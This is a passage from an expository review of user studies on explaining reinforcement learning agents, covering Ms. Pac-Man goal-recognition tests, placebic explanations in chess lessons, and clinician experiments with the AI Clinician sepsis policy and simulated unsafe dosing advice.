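Only the video did clearly better than chance for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for eating pills and ghosts. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right. About five would do so by guessing at random, and between five and nine did with the other explanations.

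People shown the chart of expected rewards also scored above chance overall, but mainly because of one goal. Their accuracy was 50.5 per cent for the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy averaged about 30 per cent for the other three goals.

When shown the sentence about the next action, people recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose "survive" for 36 per cent of all questions with this explanation, so a general tendency to choose that answer accounts for much of their success. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than to die.

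People were worst at naming the agent's goal when they saw the saliency map, which was made with SARFA. Their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent that was trying to die, 37 of 100 answers said that it was trying to eat dots. Yet SARFA did best in Huber and colleagues' automated tests at showing what favoured the chosen action. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread a map when the features they consider important for a goal differ from those the network uses.

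The comparison is somewhat unfair to the map and the sentence, since both describe a single action and neither was designed to reveal a goal. The video had an advantage because a person who watches an agent chase ghosts can infer that goal without learning anything about how its network chooses a move. The study had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so it can't show how much any of the four explanations added. The sentence about the next action comes closest to a no-explanation condition, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a baseline.

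People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were right, but five answers are too few to draw a conclusion from. With the map, people were confident in nearly half their answers, but about three-quarters of those were wrong.

Ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the explanations. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, although their accuracy in naming the goal was near chance with the sentence. They rated the chart of rewards lowest for confidence, ease and understanding, although it ranked second for accuracy.

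Towers and colleagues list several faults in their study. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. Four questions per explanation were too few, so a single mistake had a large effect on a participant's score. Participants answered comprehension questions before the task and before each kind of explanation, but no later attention checks caught people who were answering without paying attention. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which could make an accurate explanation look wrong.

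Confusion and inattention would usually push accuracy towards 25 per cent, so they can't account for the video's success, but they may have hidden some benefit from the other explanations.

### Empty explanations in a chess lesson

Even a control group that receives no explanation may be too easy to beat. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) suspected that almost any coherent sentence would please people more than no explanation, so they added a group that received placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information.

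Participants practised chess puzzles about forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. After a wrong move, the program recommended the best one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The last group saw an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. The score was

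$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}}$$

so people scored highest if they solved a puzzle quickly and with few mistakes.

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group with no explanation, but its average fell by 21 per cent in the test. In the test, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. The actionable group also scored higher than the group with no explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that actionable explanations were better than none.

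None of this showed in the ratings, where the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how much they thought the explanations explained. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that coherent explanations satisfy people whatever their quality. That conclusion is too strong, because the study had only about 30 respondents per group and could easily have missed a real difference. They also predicted that empty explanations would please people more than none, but the results did not support this. They suspect that the display annoyed people by blurring the board whenever an explanation appeared. They do cite a small earlier study by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations in a nutrition app raised perceived trust about as much as real ones.

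The test scores also have weaknesses. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people didn't finish, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. They discarded about 44 per cent of attempts in each group, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any group. But the remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, and Shymanski and colleagues describe no adjustment for repeated attempts by the same person.

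More importantly, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. The experiment shows that people learn more about forks from a sentence about forks than from an uninformative one, but it didn't test whether an explanation computed from a reinforcement learning policy would teach them anything about that policy.

### Where explanations did help

Other experiments have used explanations generated from agents, with better results. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some coloured objects on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The program chose the dangerous object after each person's first guess, so that every first guess was wrong and participants had to correct their view of the agent.

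After each guess, participants saw the correct answer, either alone or with an explanation. The new kind of explanation compared the two routes, for example by describing one as passing near dangerous blue obstacles and the other as feeling safer. Of the 21 people who saw these explanations, 18 (86 per cent) got both of the next two predictions right, compared with 11 (55 per cent) of the 20 who saw only the answer. The new explanations also did better than a heat map of the agent's values and a comparison of average Q values, but these differences were not statistically significant.

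The explanations identified the dangerous object, which people needed to know to make the next prediction. That makes the explanations useful, but it doesn't show whether they were faithful. Alabdulkarim and colleagues produced them with extra models trained alongside the agent, and the combined outputs of these models predicted the agent's actions correctly 72 per cent of the time. This result measures surrogate fidelity, although they call it a test of faithfulness.

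Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed. Seventy participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple virtual world after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw images of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. To identify the cause, participants had to pick both the right object and the right description of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16.

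People who saw the images were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who did not. They also reported more satisfaction and less mental effort. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the agents on one fixed layout so that any change to it would disrupt their behaviour. The images could therefore show something close to the original layout, and participants could find the fault by spotting the difference. An agent trained in varied conditions might fail for reasons that are harder to show in an image.

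The same group reported more trust, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios. If this was trust in the agent, the increase is hard to count as a success. In an earlier experiment with 120 people, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), explanations based on cause and effect helped participants predict what a StarCraft II agent would do but had no significant effect on trust.

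### From players to doctors and fund managers

Saulières describes Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between tests in which experts do their real task and tests in which lay people stand in for them. The game studies are the second kind. They are cheaper and make it easier to recruit enough people, but their accuracy figures may not apply in a hospital or an investment firm.

These studies provide a little evidence on whether participants' backgrounds matter. Shymanski and colleagues found no link between people's ratings of their own chess skill and their scores. Towers and colleagues found that age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and the game together accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and took this to mean that no characteristic was a useful predictor. But both teams recruited members of the public online, so neither result shows how years of professional training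 would affect performance.

A doctor may recognise that an explanation makes no medical sense when a lay person would accept it. But expertise also brings strong expectations. The Ms. Pac-Man players tended to assume that an agent's goal was to survive, and a doctor will naturally assume that a sepsis agent's goal is to save the patient. That assumption could make it harder to notice that a policy has learned to imitate the withdrawal of treatment, as Ren and Liao suspected one of their policies had.

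Naming the agent's goal is also a more natural test for the developers who check the policy than for doctors, who usually know the official goal and have to decide whether to give a particular dose to a particular patient. The test may suit fund managers better than doctors. An agent rewarded only for returns and one also penalized for risk could hold similar portfolios for months, and a manager would want to know which one was running the fund.

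The warning about ratings applies outside games more readily than the percentages do. If players can feel confident and be wrong, researchers should check before treating doctors' confidence as a sign of understanding. In simulated intensive care, researchers have compared clinicians' ratings of explanations with records of where they looked.

Ratings are still useful. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to keep them alongside objective measures, partly because people's opinions affect whether they adopt a system. A busy doctor who finds an explanation tedious will probably stop reading it, even if it did well in an experiment where people had to look at it. Towers and colleagues also needed ratings to find that people were overconfident, and participants' comments alerted them to the confusing instructions.

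People's opinions of an explanation sometimes match their performance. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' experiment, 89 per cent of the people who described their explanation as useful got both predictions right. Researchers can also make an explanation optional and record how often people open it after the first week, to check directly whether they dislike it enough to ignore it.

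## Sepsis advice explained to 24 intensive care clinicians

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 24 clinicians who treat sepsis in intensive care, whereas the game studies mostly tested them on lay people. The advice being explained came from a version of the AI Clinician. Researchers had disputed the quality of that agent's advice for years, so a clinician who rejected it may have been right, however good the explanation was.

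### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the agent in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. The agent can choose from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses doctors gave.

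The agent estimates the effects of treatment by counting what happened to recorded patients. Suppose 40 patients in some state received a certain pair of doses, and four hours later 30 were in a state worth 80 and 10 were in a state worth 20. The pair of doses is worth 0.99 × (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20) = 64.35. The agent starts with a random policy, calculates what every state is worth under it, switches each state to the doses with the highest value, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

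The finished policy is a table with 750 rows, not a neural network, so anyone can look up the advice for any state. But the table doesn't show what the patients in state 517 have in common, or why one pair of doses scored higher there than another.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on the records of 128 other intensive care units. Off-policy evaluation scored the agent at 84.5 and the doctors at 56.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. The agent would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the doctors. Patients whose doses happened to be close to the agent's advice had the lowest death rate.

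### The dispute over the advice

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues had built for the original paper, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors' real treatment. Jeter and colleagues concluded that the scoring favoured healthy patients who needed little treatment and ignored the difficult cases in which the agent and the doctors disagreed.

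Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the agent, replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agree that the score of the no-drug policy is misleading, because the weighting discards patients who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest. They deny that the agent's own score has this fault. If it did, they argue, the agent would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This argument is only partly convincing, because the doses come from the table of transitions and the researchers apply the weighting only later, when they score the finished policies and pick the best of the 500. The doses are therefore weak evidence of whether the score is biased.

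Jeter and colleagues also suggest that the agent learns to withhold treatment from very sick patients to avoid the penalty for their deaths. They attribute this to the weighting too, but the counting is a more likely cause. If doctors gave a large dose mainly to patients who looked sicker than their measurements indicated, the dose will look harmful in the table.

To see how such an agent would treat a patient, Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the agent advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues correctly object that this was a different model, trained on different patients in one-hour steps, and that one chosen patient proves nothing about their own model. They add that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated a very low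 pressure for more than ten hours, so the case was probably unusual.

The criticism of the four-hour steps is harder to dismiss. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within four hours. The record for that step may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, so the agent could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. They defend early, low doses of vasopressor because large volumes of fluid can also do harm. They also defend rewarding the agent only for survival, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes led to more deaths.

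As evidence of safety, the paper reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the agent recommended an action that doctors chose 5 per cent of the time or less. Its advice may be most useful in those states, but it also has the fewest patients to learn from there.

The two teams disagreed least about explanations. The original paper described the agent's advice as individualised and clinically interpretable. To support this, Komorowski and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict whether the agent would give a drug. They ranked the variables by importance to the classifier and found the ranking medically sensible. Jeter and colleagues replied that a ranking over all patients does not explain why a particular patient should get a particular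 dose. Komorowski and colleagues accepted this and described the agent as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

### Four patients and four displays

Sivaraman and colleagues tried to explain the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients, which is what a clinician at the bedside needs. They retrained the system on 18,143 patients from newer records at the same hospital. The retrained policy scored 83.8, close to the original, but they calculated the score with the method that Jeter and colleagues had criticised.

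The 24 participants worked for one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on the ward. Three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who also make treatment decisions. Each participant decided on screen how to treat four patients from the records while thinking aloud. The researchers called the agent "Sepsis-AI" so that anyone who had followed the controversy would not recognise it.

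They picked moments at which the model's advice differed from what the largest group of doctors had done for patients in the same state. This was a sensible choice, because advice that repeats what a doctor already plans to do reveals little about its influence. The patients appeared in random order, but the displays always came in the same order:

- no advice
- a sentence recommending doses of fluid and vasopressor
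- the sentence with a SHAP chart of five variables
- the sentence with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's estimate of their value and coloured by how often doctors had chosen them.

For each drug, participants then chose whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They also rated the case and the advice on scales from 1 to 7.

### Better ratings and similar decisions

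The table gives the main differences in the ratings.

| Rating | Displays compared | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the advice | SHAP chart against sentence alone | +0.83 | 0.24 to 1.43 |
| Effect of the advice on confidence | SHAP chart against sentence alone | +1.08 | 0.51 to 1.66 |
| Difficulty of the case | SHAP chart against no advice | +0.79 | 0.14 to 1.45 |
| Difficulty of the case | Ranked treatments against no advice | +1.08 | 0.46 to 1.71 |

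After Sivaraman and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the increase in difficulty with the SHAP chart was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Participants also rated their confidence in each decision right after making it, and these ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Although participants believed that advice with a SHAP chart raised their confidence more, their confidence in the decisions themselves had not clearly risen.

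The fixed order of the displays weakens all these comparisons. Every clinician first saw the agent's advice as a bare sentence and saw the SHAP chart one patient later, so some of the gain in usefulness may have come from getting used to the system. Cases may also have seemed harder at the end because people were tired. Sivaraman and colleagues fixed the order to let participants learn the interface gradually, and they randomised the patients, which at least meant that the hardest case did not always appear with the same display. No participant saw an uninformative chart. Empty explanations are suspected of pleasing people too, so a chart of any five familiar measurements might have produced some of the same gain.

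The explanations had no visible effect on the decisions. Participants matched the agent's choice for both drugs about 42 per cent of the time, whichever form the advice took, and 33 per cent of the time when they had not seen the advice. But each display accounts for only 24 decisions, so these percentages represent about ten and eight decisions. A standard 95 per cent interval for ten out of 24 runs from roughly 25 to 61 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a large effect.

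Agreement was also a rough measure. The agent recommended exact doses, but participants chose only a direction, so someone who wanted to give a litre of fluid could count as agreeing with advice to give a few spoonfuls. In two of the four cases, most attending physicians in the study chose the same direction as the agent without seeing its advice, so agreement in those cases does not necessarily mean that anyone followed the agent.

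The advice may have led participants away from the attending physicians' usual choice without persuading them to follow the agent, though Sivaraman and colleagues report that the pattern was not statistically significant. Participants matched the usual choice 63 per cent of the time without advice and 50 per cent of the time with it. When participants had advice, 36 of their decisions departed from the usual choice, and only six of those fully matched the agent's recommendation. The 63 per cent figure was bound to be high because the researchers defined the usual choice by what attending physicians did without advice, and the figure includes those same decisions.

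### What the SHAP chart explained

Clinicians rated the advice more useful when it came with a chart of the five variables that contributed most to placing the patient in one of 750 groups, or states. To make the chart, Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each state to predict whether a patient belonged to it, then applied SHAP to the classifiers. They used XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The chart did not explain why the agent had recommended the treatment, because none of the classifiers predicted treatments.

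Suppose two groups of patients differ mainly in blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, and the agent recommends a vasopressor for both. For a patient in the group with lower levels, blood urea nitrogen could rank first on the chart because it separates the two groups, even though moving the patient to the other group wouldn't change the advice. The agent chooses a vasopressor based on what happened to earlier patients in the group after each treatment, which the chart doesn't show.

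At least one participant took the chart as a reason for the treatment. This clinician could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen would lead to giving fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the advice. The decision may have been a good one, but the chart had never linked blood urea nitrogen to fluids. Another participant had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, was surprised to find blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead, and described spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendations came from. Ratings alone would have hidden these misunderstandings. The researchers found them by having practising clinicians think aloud about a real policy and real patients, which is the best feature of the study.

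Even as an account of the grouping, the chart was indirect. The clustering program in the original agent puts a patient with measurements x in the group whose centre c is nearest. The patient's squared distance from each centre is a sum over the measurements, so one can compare the chosen group k with a rival group m exactly:

$$\lVert x-c_m\rVert^2-\lVert x-c_k\rVert^2=\sum_j\left[(x_j-c_{m,j})^2-(x_j-c_{k,j})^2\right]$$

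Each term in the sum is the amount that one measurement contributes to placing the patient in group k rather than group m. Calculating these terms doesn't require a classifier, but someone still has to choose group m as the comparison. An XGBoost classifier approximates the grouping rule, and its errors would carry over into the chart.

Sivaraman and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried other classifiers and other ways of ranking the variables, and chose XGBoost with SHAP because it gave simpler and more "clinically sensible" explanations. Simplicity is a fair reason to choose between equally accurate methods, but a method may produce sensible charts by leaving out whatever is strange about the groups. If the agent had grouped patients for a medically absurd reason, a doctor would want the chart to reveal it. The choice also affects the ratings, because the researchers picked the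 chart partly for how it would look to a clinician.

The choice was also practical. Sivaraman and colleagues note that explanation methods designed for reinforcement learning generally require either training the agent differently or having an accurate model of how patients change over time. They list as a limitation that the chart covers only the grouping. Still, a direct check would have been easy for this agent. One could change the variable at the top of the chart, along with whatever normally changes with it, find the patient's new group and look up the advice in the table. If the advice stayed the same, the chart should not present that variable as a reason for the treatment.

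The chart of ranked treatments came closer to answering the question a doctor would ask, because it compared the recommended treatment with others, but it did not show why one treatment scored higher. One clinician followed the advice after wrongly taking a higher score to mean that earlier patients had done better on that treatment. The score is a Q value, which is calculated as if the agent will also make all the later choices, so it is not a record of how patients fared.

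### Taking part of the advice

From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of responding to the advice. Each clinician made three decisions with it.

| Behaviour | Clinicians | Decisions | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | It never changed the decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | They accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | They accepted all of it or none of it |
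| Rely | 2 | 6 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians who ignored the advice had usually made up their minds before reading it, but it still reassured some of them or made them doubt themselves. The three who considered the advice followed it when they were unsure and otherwise dismissed it.

Half of the clinicians negotiated, either accepting the advice on one drug but not the other, or accepting the treatment but changing the dose or timing. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if they didn't work. Recording only whether the clinician followed the advice, yes or no, would misrepresent such a response. The clinicians who negotiated rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, compared with 2.8 from everyone else, even though it made no difference to half of their decisions.

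Three decisions per clinician are too few to show that someone is a negotiator by temperament, and only two clinicians relied on the advice, which is too few to describe how clinicians do so. The categories are evidence that partial acceptance is common, but weaker evidence of how common it is. They did not appear to follow seniority, since both clinicians who relied on the advice were attending physicians, as were five of the seven who ignored it.

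Many objections concerned the agent rather than the explanation. Its dose levels divide the recorded doses into quarters, and most four-hour steps involved little fluid, so it sometimes recommended only 75 millilitres over four hours. One clinician compared this to sprinkling water on the patient. Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eight expected the agent to follow standard guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors, and one began to lose faith when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. Jeter and colleagues had warned of this kind of recommendation. A more faithful explanation would not have resolved these objections and might have given clinicians more reasons to object.

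Eleven participants also wanted information that the agent did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient's circulation responds to raising the legs. They couldn't get it in the study either, so the advice may have influenced them more than it would at the bedside.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that negotiation comes closest to appropriate reliance. This is reasonable, since a clinician who can accept only the good parts of a recommendation has an advantage over one who must accept or reject all of it. But the researchers could not tell which parts were good, because nobody knows what would have happened to these four patients under another treatment, and the study had no independent ratings of the options.

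### A larger test with expert ratings

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) filled that gap with a follow-up study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, which gave six difficult cases to 228 critical care physicians across the United States. Beforehand, five experts who had not seen the advice rated every available treatment for each case, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it was one of the top-rated treatments. The advice came from a model that found the 100 most similar patients in the records and recommended the treatment after which the fewest had died. The study compared ways of presenting this advice, but it did not use the AI Clinician or test SHAP charts.

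| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation made much better decisions than they would have by always following it, and significantly better decisions than physicians told what to avoid. None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice. The single recommendation came close, with odds of an optimal decision 1.69 times as high as with no advice (95 per cent interval 1.10 to 2.58, p = 0.077 after correction for several comparisons).

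Partial acceptance seems to account for much of the gap between the physicians and the model. The researchers arranged the treatments in a grid, by fluids and vasopressors, and measured how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one. When the recommendation was good, such choices fell from 48.7 per cent of decisions without advice to 21.3 per cent with it. When it was poor, they rose from 25.5 to 38.8 per cent, though the increase was not statistically significant. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

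However, bad advice also influenced the physicians. A single recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0 to 26.8 per cent, and the increase was not significantly different for good and poor recommendations. The evidence that partial acceptance helped is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data and it depends on where the best treatments lay in six cases. When a poor recommendation was one step from an optimal treatment, a physician who moved part of the way towards the recommendation could choose the optimal treatment without having judged the advice correctly. If the best treatment had been on the other side of the grid, the same compromise could have made the decision worse.

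## Safe and unsafe advice in simulated intensive care

A group at Imperial College London, which includes some of the AI Clinician's developers, asked intensive care doctors for exact doses of fluid and vasopressor so it could measure how much advice changed those doses. Recording only whether a doctor agreed with a recommendation would have missed doctors who partly followed it. The group published three papers on this between 2023 and 2025. The first reports an experiment on a computer screen, and the other two both report a single experiment in a simulated hospital ward.

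### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 doctors the records of real patients and asked what doses they would give over the next hour. Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four of them for practice. For the other 12, the screen showed one of the following:

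- the patient's data alone
- the data and a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation.

Every doctor saw all four displays, but with different patients. For each patient, the researchers could therefore compare the doses doctors chose with each display to the doses other doctors chose from the data alone. The table gives the average differences, with vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

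| Added to the patient's data | Fluid (ml/h) | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| Advice with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of advice, but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation did not visibly change how far the advice shifted the doses.

These figures ignore direction, so they can't show whether doctors moved towards the advice. A dose 50 ml/h above the usual one and a dose 50 ml/h below it both count as 50. Some of each difference is also ordinary disagreement, because two groups of doctors would rarely choose identical doses even without advice. Advice also affected how much doctors disagreed. Their doses spread out when the recommended dose was higher than the usual one, presumably because some followed it and others didn't, and moved closer together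 when it was lower.

The explanation that Nagendran and colleagues displayed was a poor one. It listed, in order, the patient's five measurements that were closest to the average of the group in which the AI Clinician had placed the patient. But a measurement can be just as close to the average of every other group. If the patient's temperature is 37.0 °C, and the average is 37.0 °C in both the chosen group and the next closest group, temperature would come first on the list, although it gives no reason to choose one group over the other. Like the SHAP chart that Sivaraman and colleagues used, the list also concerned the grouping and not the choice of treatment.

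Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here, because an agent may be valuable for finding patterns that doctors don't recognise, but doctors are unlikely to find those patterns persuasive. A simpler possibility is that the doctors read the list as reasons for the dose, which it was not.

Doctors also rated the explanations low for usefulness, with averages of 2.2 out of 5 from trainees and 2.0 from consultants. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that ratings are a doubtful measure of medical explanations. Ratings are certainly a doubtful measure of influence, but a doctor might value an explanation because it exposed a reason to reject the advice, and would then rate it highly and follow the advice least.

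Nobody knows the best doses for these 24 patients, so the experiment could not show whether advice or explanations improved anyone's decisions.

### Six patients and an invented adviser

To test whether doctors notice dangerous advice, the group wrote advice that they knew to be dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole experiment, with 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked. The eye-tracking glasses did not work well enough on the other 19.

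Each doctor walked into a room with a mannequin in the bed, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. After examining the patient, the doctor chose doses for the next hour. A large screen then showed the recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Four explanations appeared at the same time, one in each corner:

- a description of how much better the recommended doses scored than the alternatives, in Q values
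- the predicted effect of the change in dose on the risk of death in the short term
- the five most important measurements
- the three training examples that had influenced the agent most.

Researchers do compute explanations of these kinds for reinforcement learning agents, but this study did not use one. The doctors believed that it did, and the study's researchers had told them that the system had done well on past records. The researchers explained the deception only afterwards.

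Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, and the advice for the first patient was always safe. The definition of unsafe advice drew on *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which sets out four hazardous decisions. One is to give no vasopressor and at most 20 ml/h of fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and another is to give the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure. In one of the simulated cases, the unsafe advice was to raise the vasopressor sharply in a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels.

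### How often doctors stopped the advice

After the doctors chose their final doses, the researchers asked them whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

| Advice | Cases | Doctor would stop it | Doctor would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% | 17% |
| Safe | 152 | 29% | 71% |

Doctors clearly distinguished safe advice from unsafe advice, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe treatments would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract reports that 92 per cent were stopped, a more favourable figure because it includes cases where the doctor let the treatment through but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have stopped those treatments. That may be so, but doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they had seen any advice. The share rose to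 57 per cent after unsafe advice, so some requests were a response to the danger, but a request alone doesn't show that the doctor had noticed it.

The 29 per cent is harder to judge, because a doctor who stopped a safe treatment may have had a better one in mind. "Safe" meant only that the doses were not extreme, and the doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

Festor and colleagues made the unsafe doses extreme on purpose, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. Unsafe advice was also unusually common, appearing in two of the six cases. By the 2022 definition, the real AI Clinician recommended something hazardous at 20,079 of 984,269 recorded moments, or about 2 per cent (the doctors in the records did so slightly more often). Doctors may well be less watchful when only one recommendation in fifty is hazardous than when they see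 two unsafe ones in an hour.

Other people in the room can also affect the result. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the treatment. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had meant to stop it but were persuaded to let it go ahead.

Every doctor had the four explanations on the screen in every case. No group saw the same advice without explanations, so nobody can say whether the explanations raised, lowered or did not affect the 83 per cent figure.

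### Measuring a partial change of mind

Doctors changed at least one dose after seeing the advice in 105 of the 228 cases, or 46 per cent. To express how far they moved, the researchers used a measure from earlier psychological research on advice-taking:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

Suppose a doctor first chooses 200 ml/h of fluid, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 275. The doctor has moved 75 of a possible 300, so the influence is 0.25. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. Doctors who negotiate usually score in between.

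The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the doctor's first choice, and a few such cases can distort an average. If the doctor first chooses 200, is advised 210 and settles on 230, the influence is 3. If the doctor settles on 180 instead, it is −2. If the advice equals the first choice, the formula divides by zero.

A more serious limitation is that the same score can describe a good decision or a bad one. If 500 ml/h would flood the patient's lungs, the doctor who went from 200 to 275 moved in the wrong direction. If the patient needed 500, the doctor stopped 225 short. The score also hides the size of the change, because a quarter of the way towards an extreme dose is a long way. Festor and colleagues found that influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doses tell a more worrying story:

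| Average change after | Fluid (ml/h) | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 80 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe advice | 40 | 0.08 |

The paper describes unsafe recommendations as less influential, which matches the results for the fluid but not for the vasopressor, whose doses changed eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. It is somewhat reassuring that the doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help.

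Some of this movement may not have been due to the advice. Doctors who choose a dose a second time may change it simply because they have thought again, and everyone in the simulation saw advice before the second choice. The 2023 experiment avoided this problem by comparing doctors who had advice with doctors who had none.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory illustrates why influence should not be mistaken for usefulness, because its questions had right answers. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked 167 people online to predict the final grades of Portuguese school pupils. Participants made a prediction, saw the prediction of either an accurate or an inaccurate model, and revised their own. Some also saw a LIME explanation of that model, some saw one of the other model, and some saw no explanation.

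Among people who had the accurate model, those without an explanation changed their predictions significantly more than those with the matching explanation, but their final predictions were significantly worse. The matching explanation apparently helped people judge when to change their predictions. This result is tentative because different people received each kind of explanation, and the statistical test compared the groups' average responses for each pupil. A few easily swayed people in one group could have raised its average for every pupil.

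The paper's discussion says that with the accurate model, any explanation, good or poor, made people move further. The results contradict this. People moved furthest without an explanation, and with the inaccurate model they moved less when the explanation didn't match. Both later papers by Nagendran and colleagues repeat the discussion's claim and present it as a sign that people may trust advice merely because it comes with an explanation. That may be true, but this experiment is poor evidence for it.

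### Where the doctors looked

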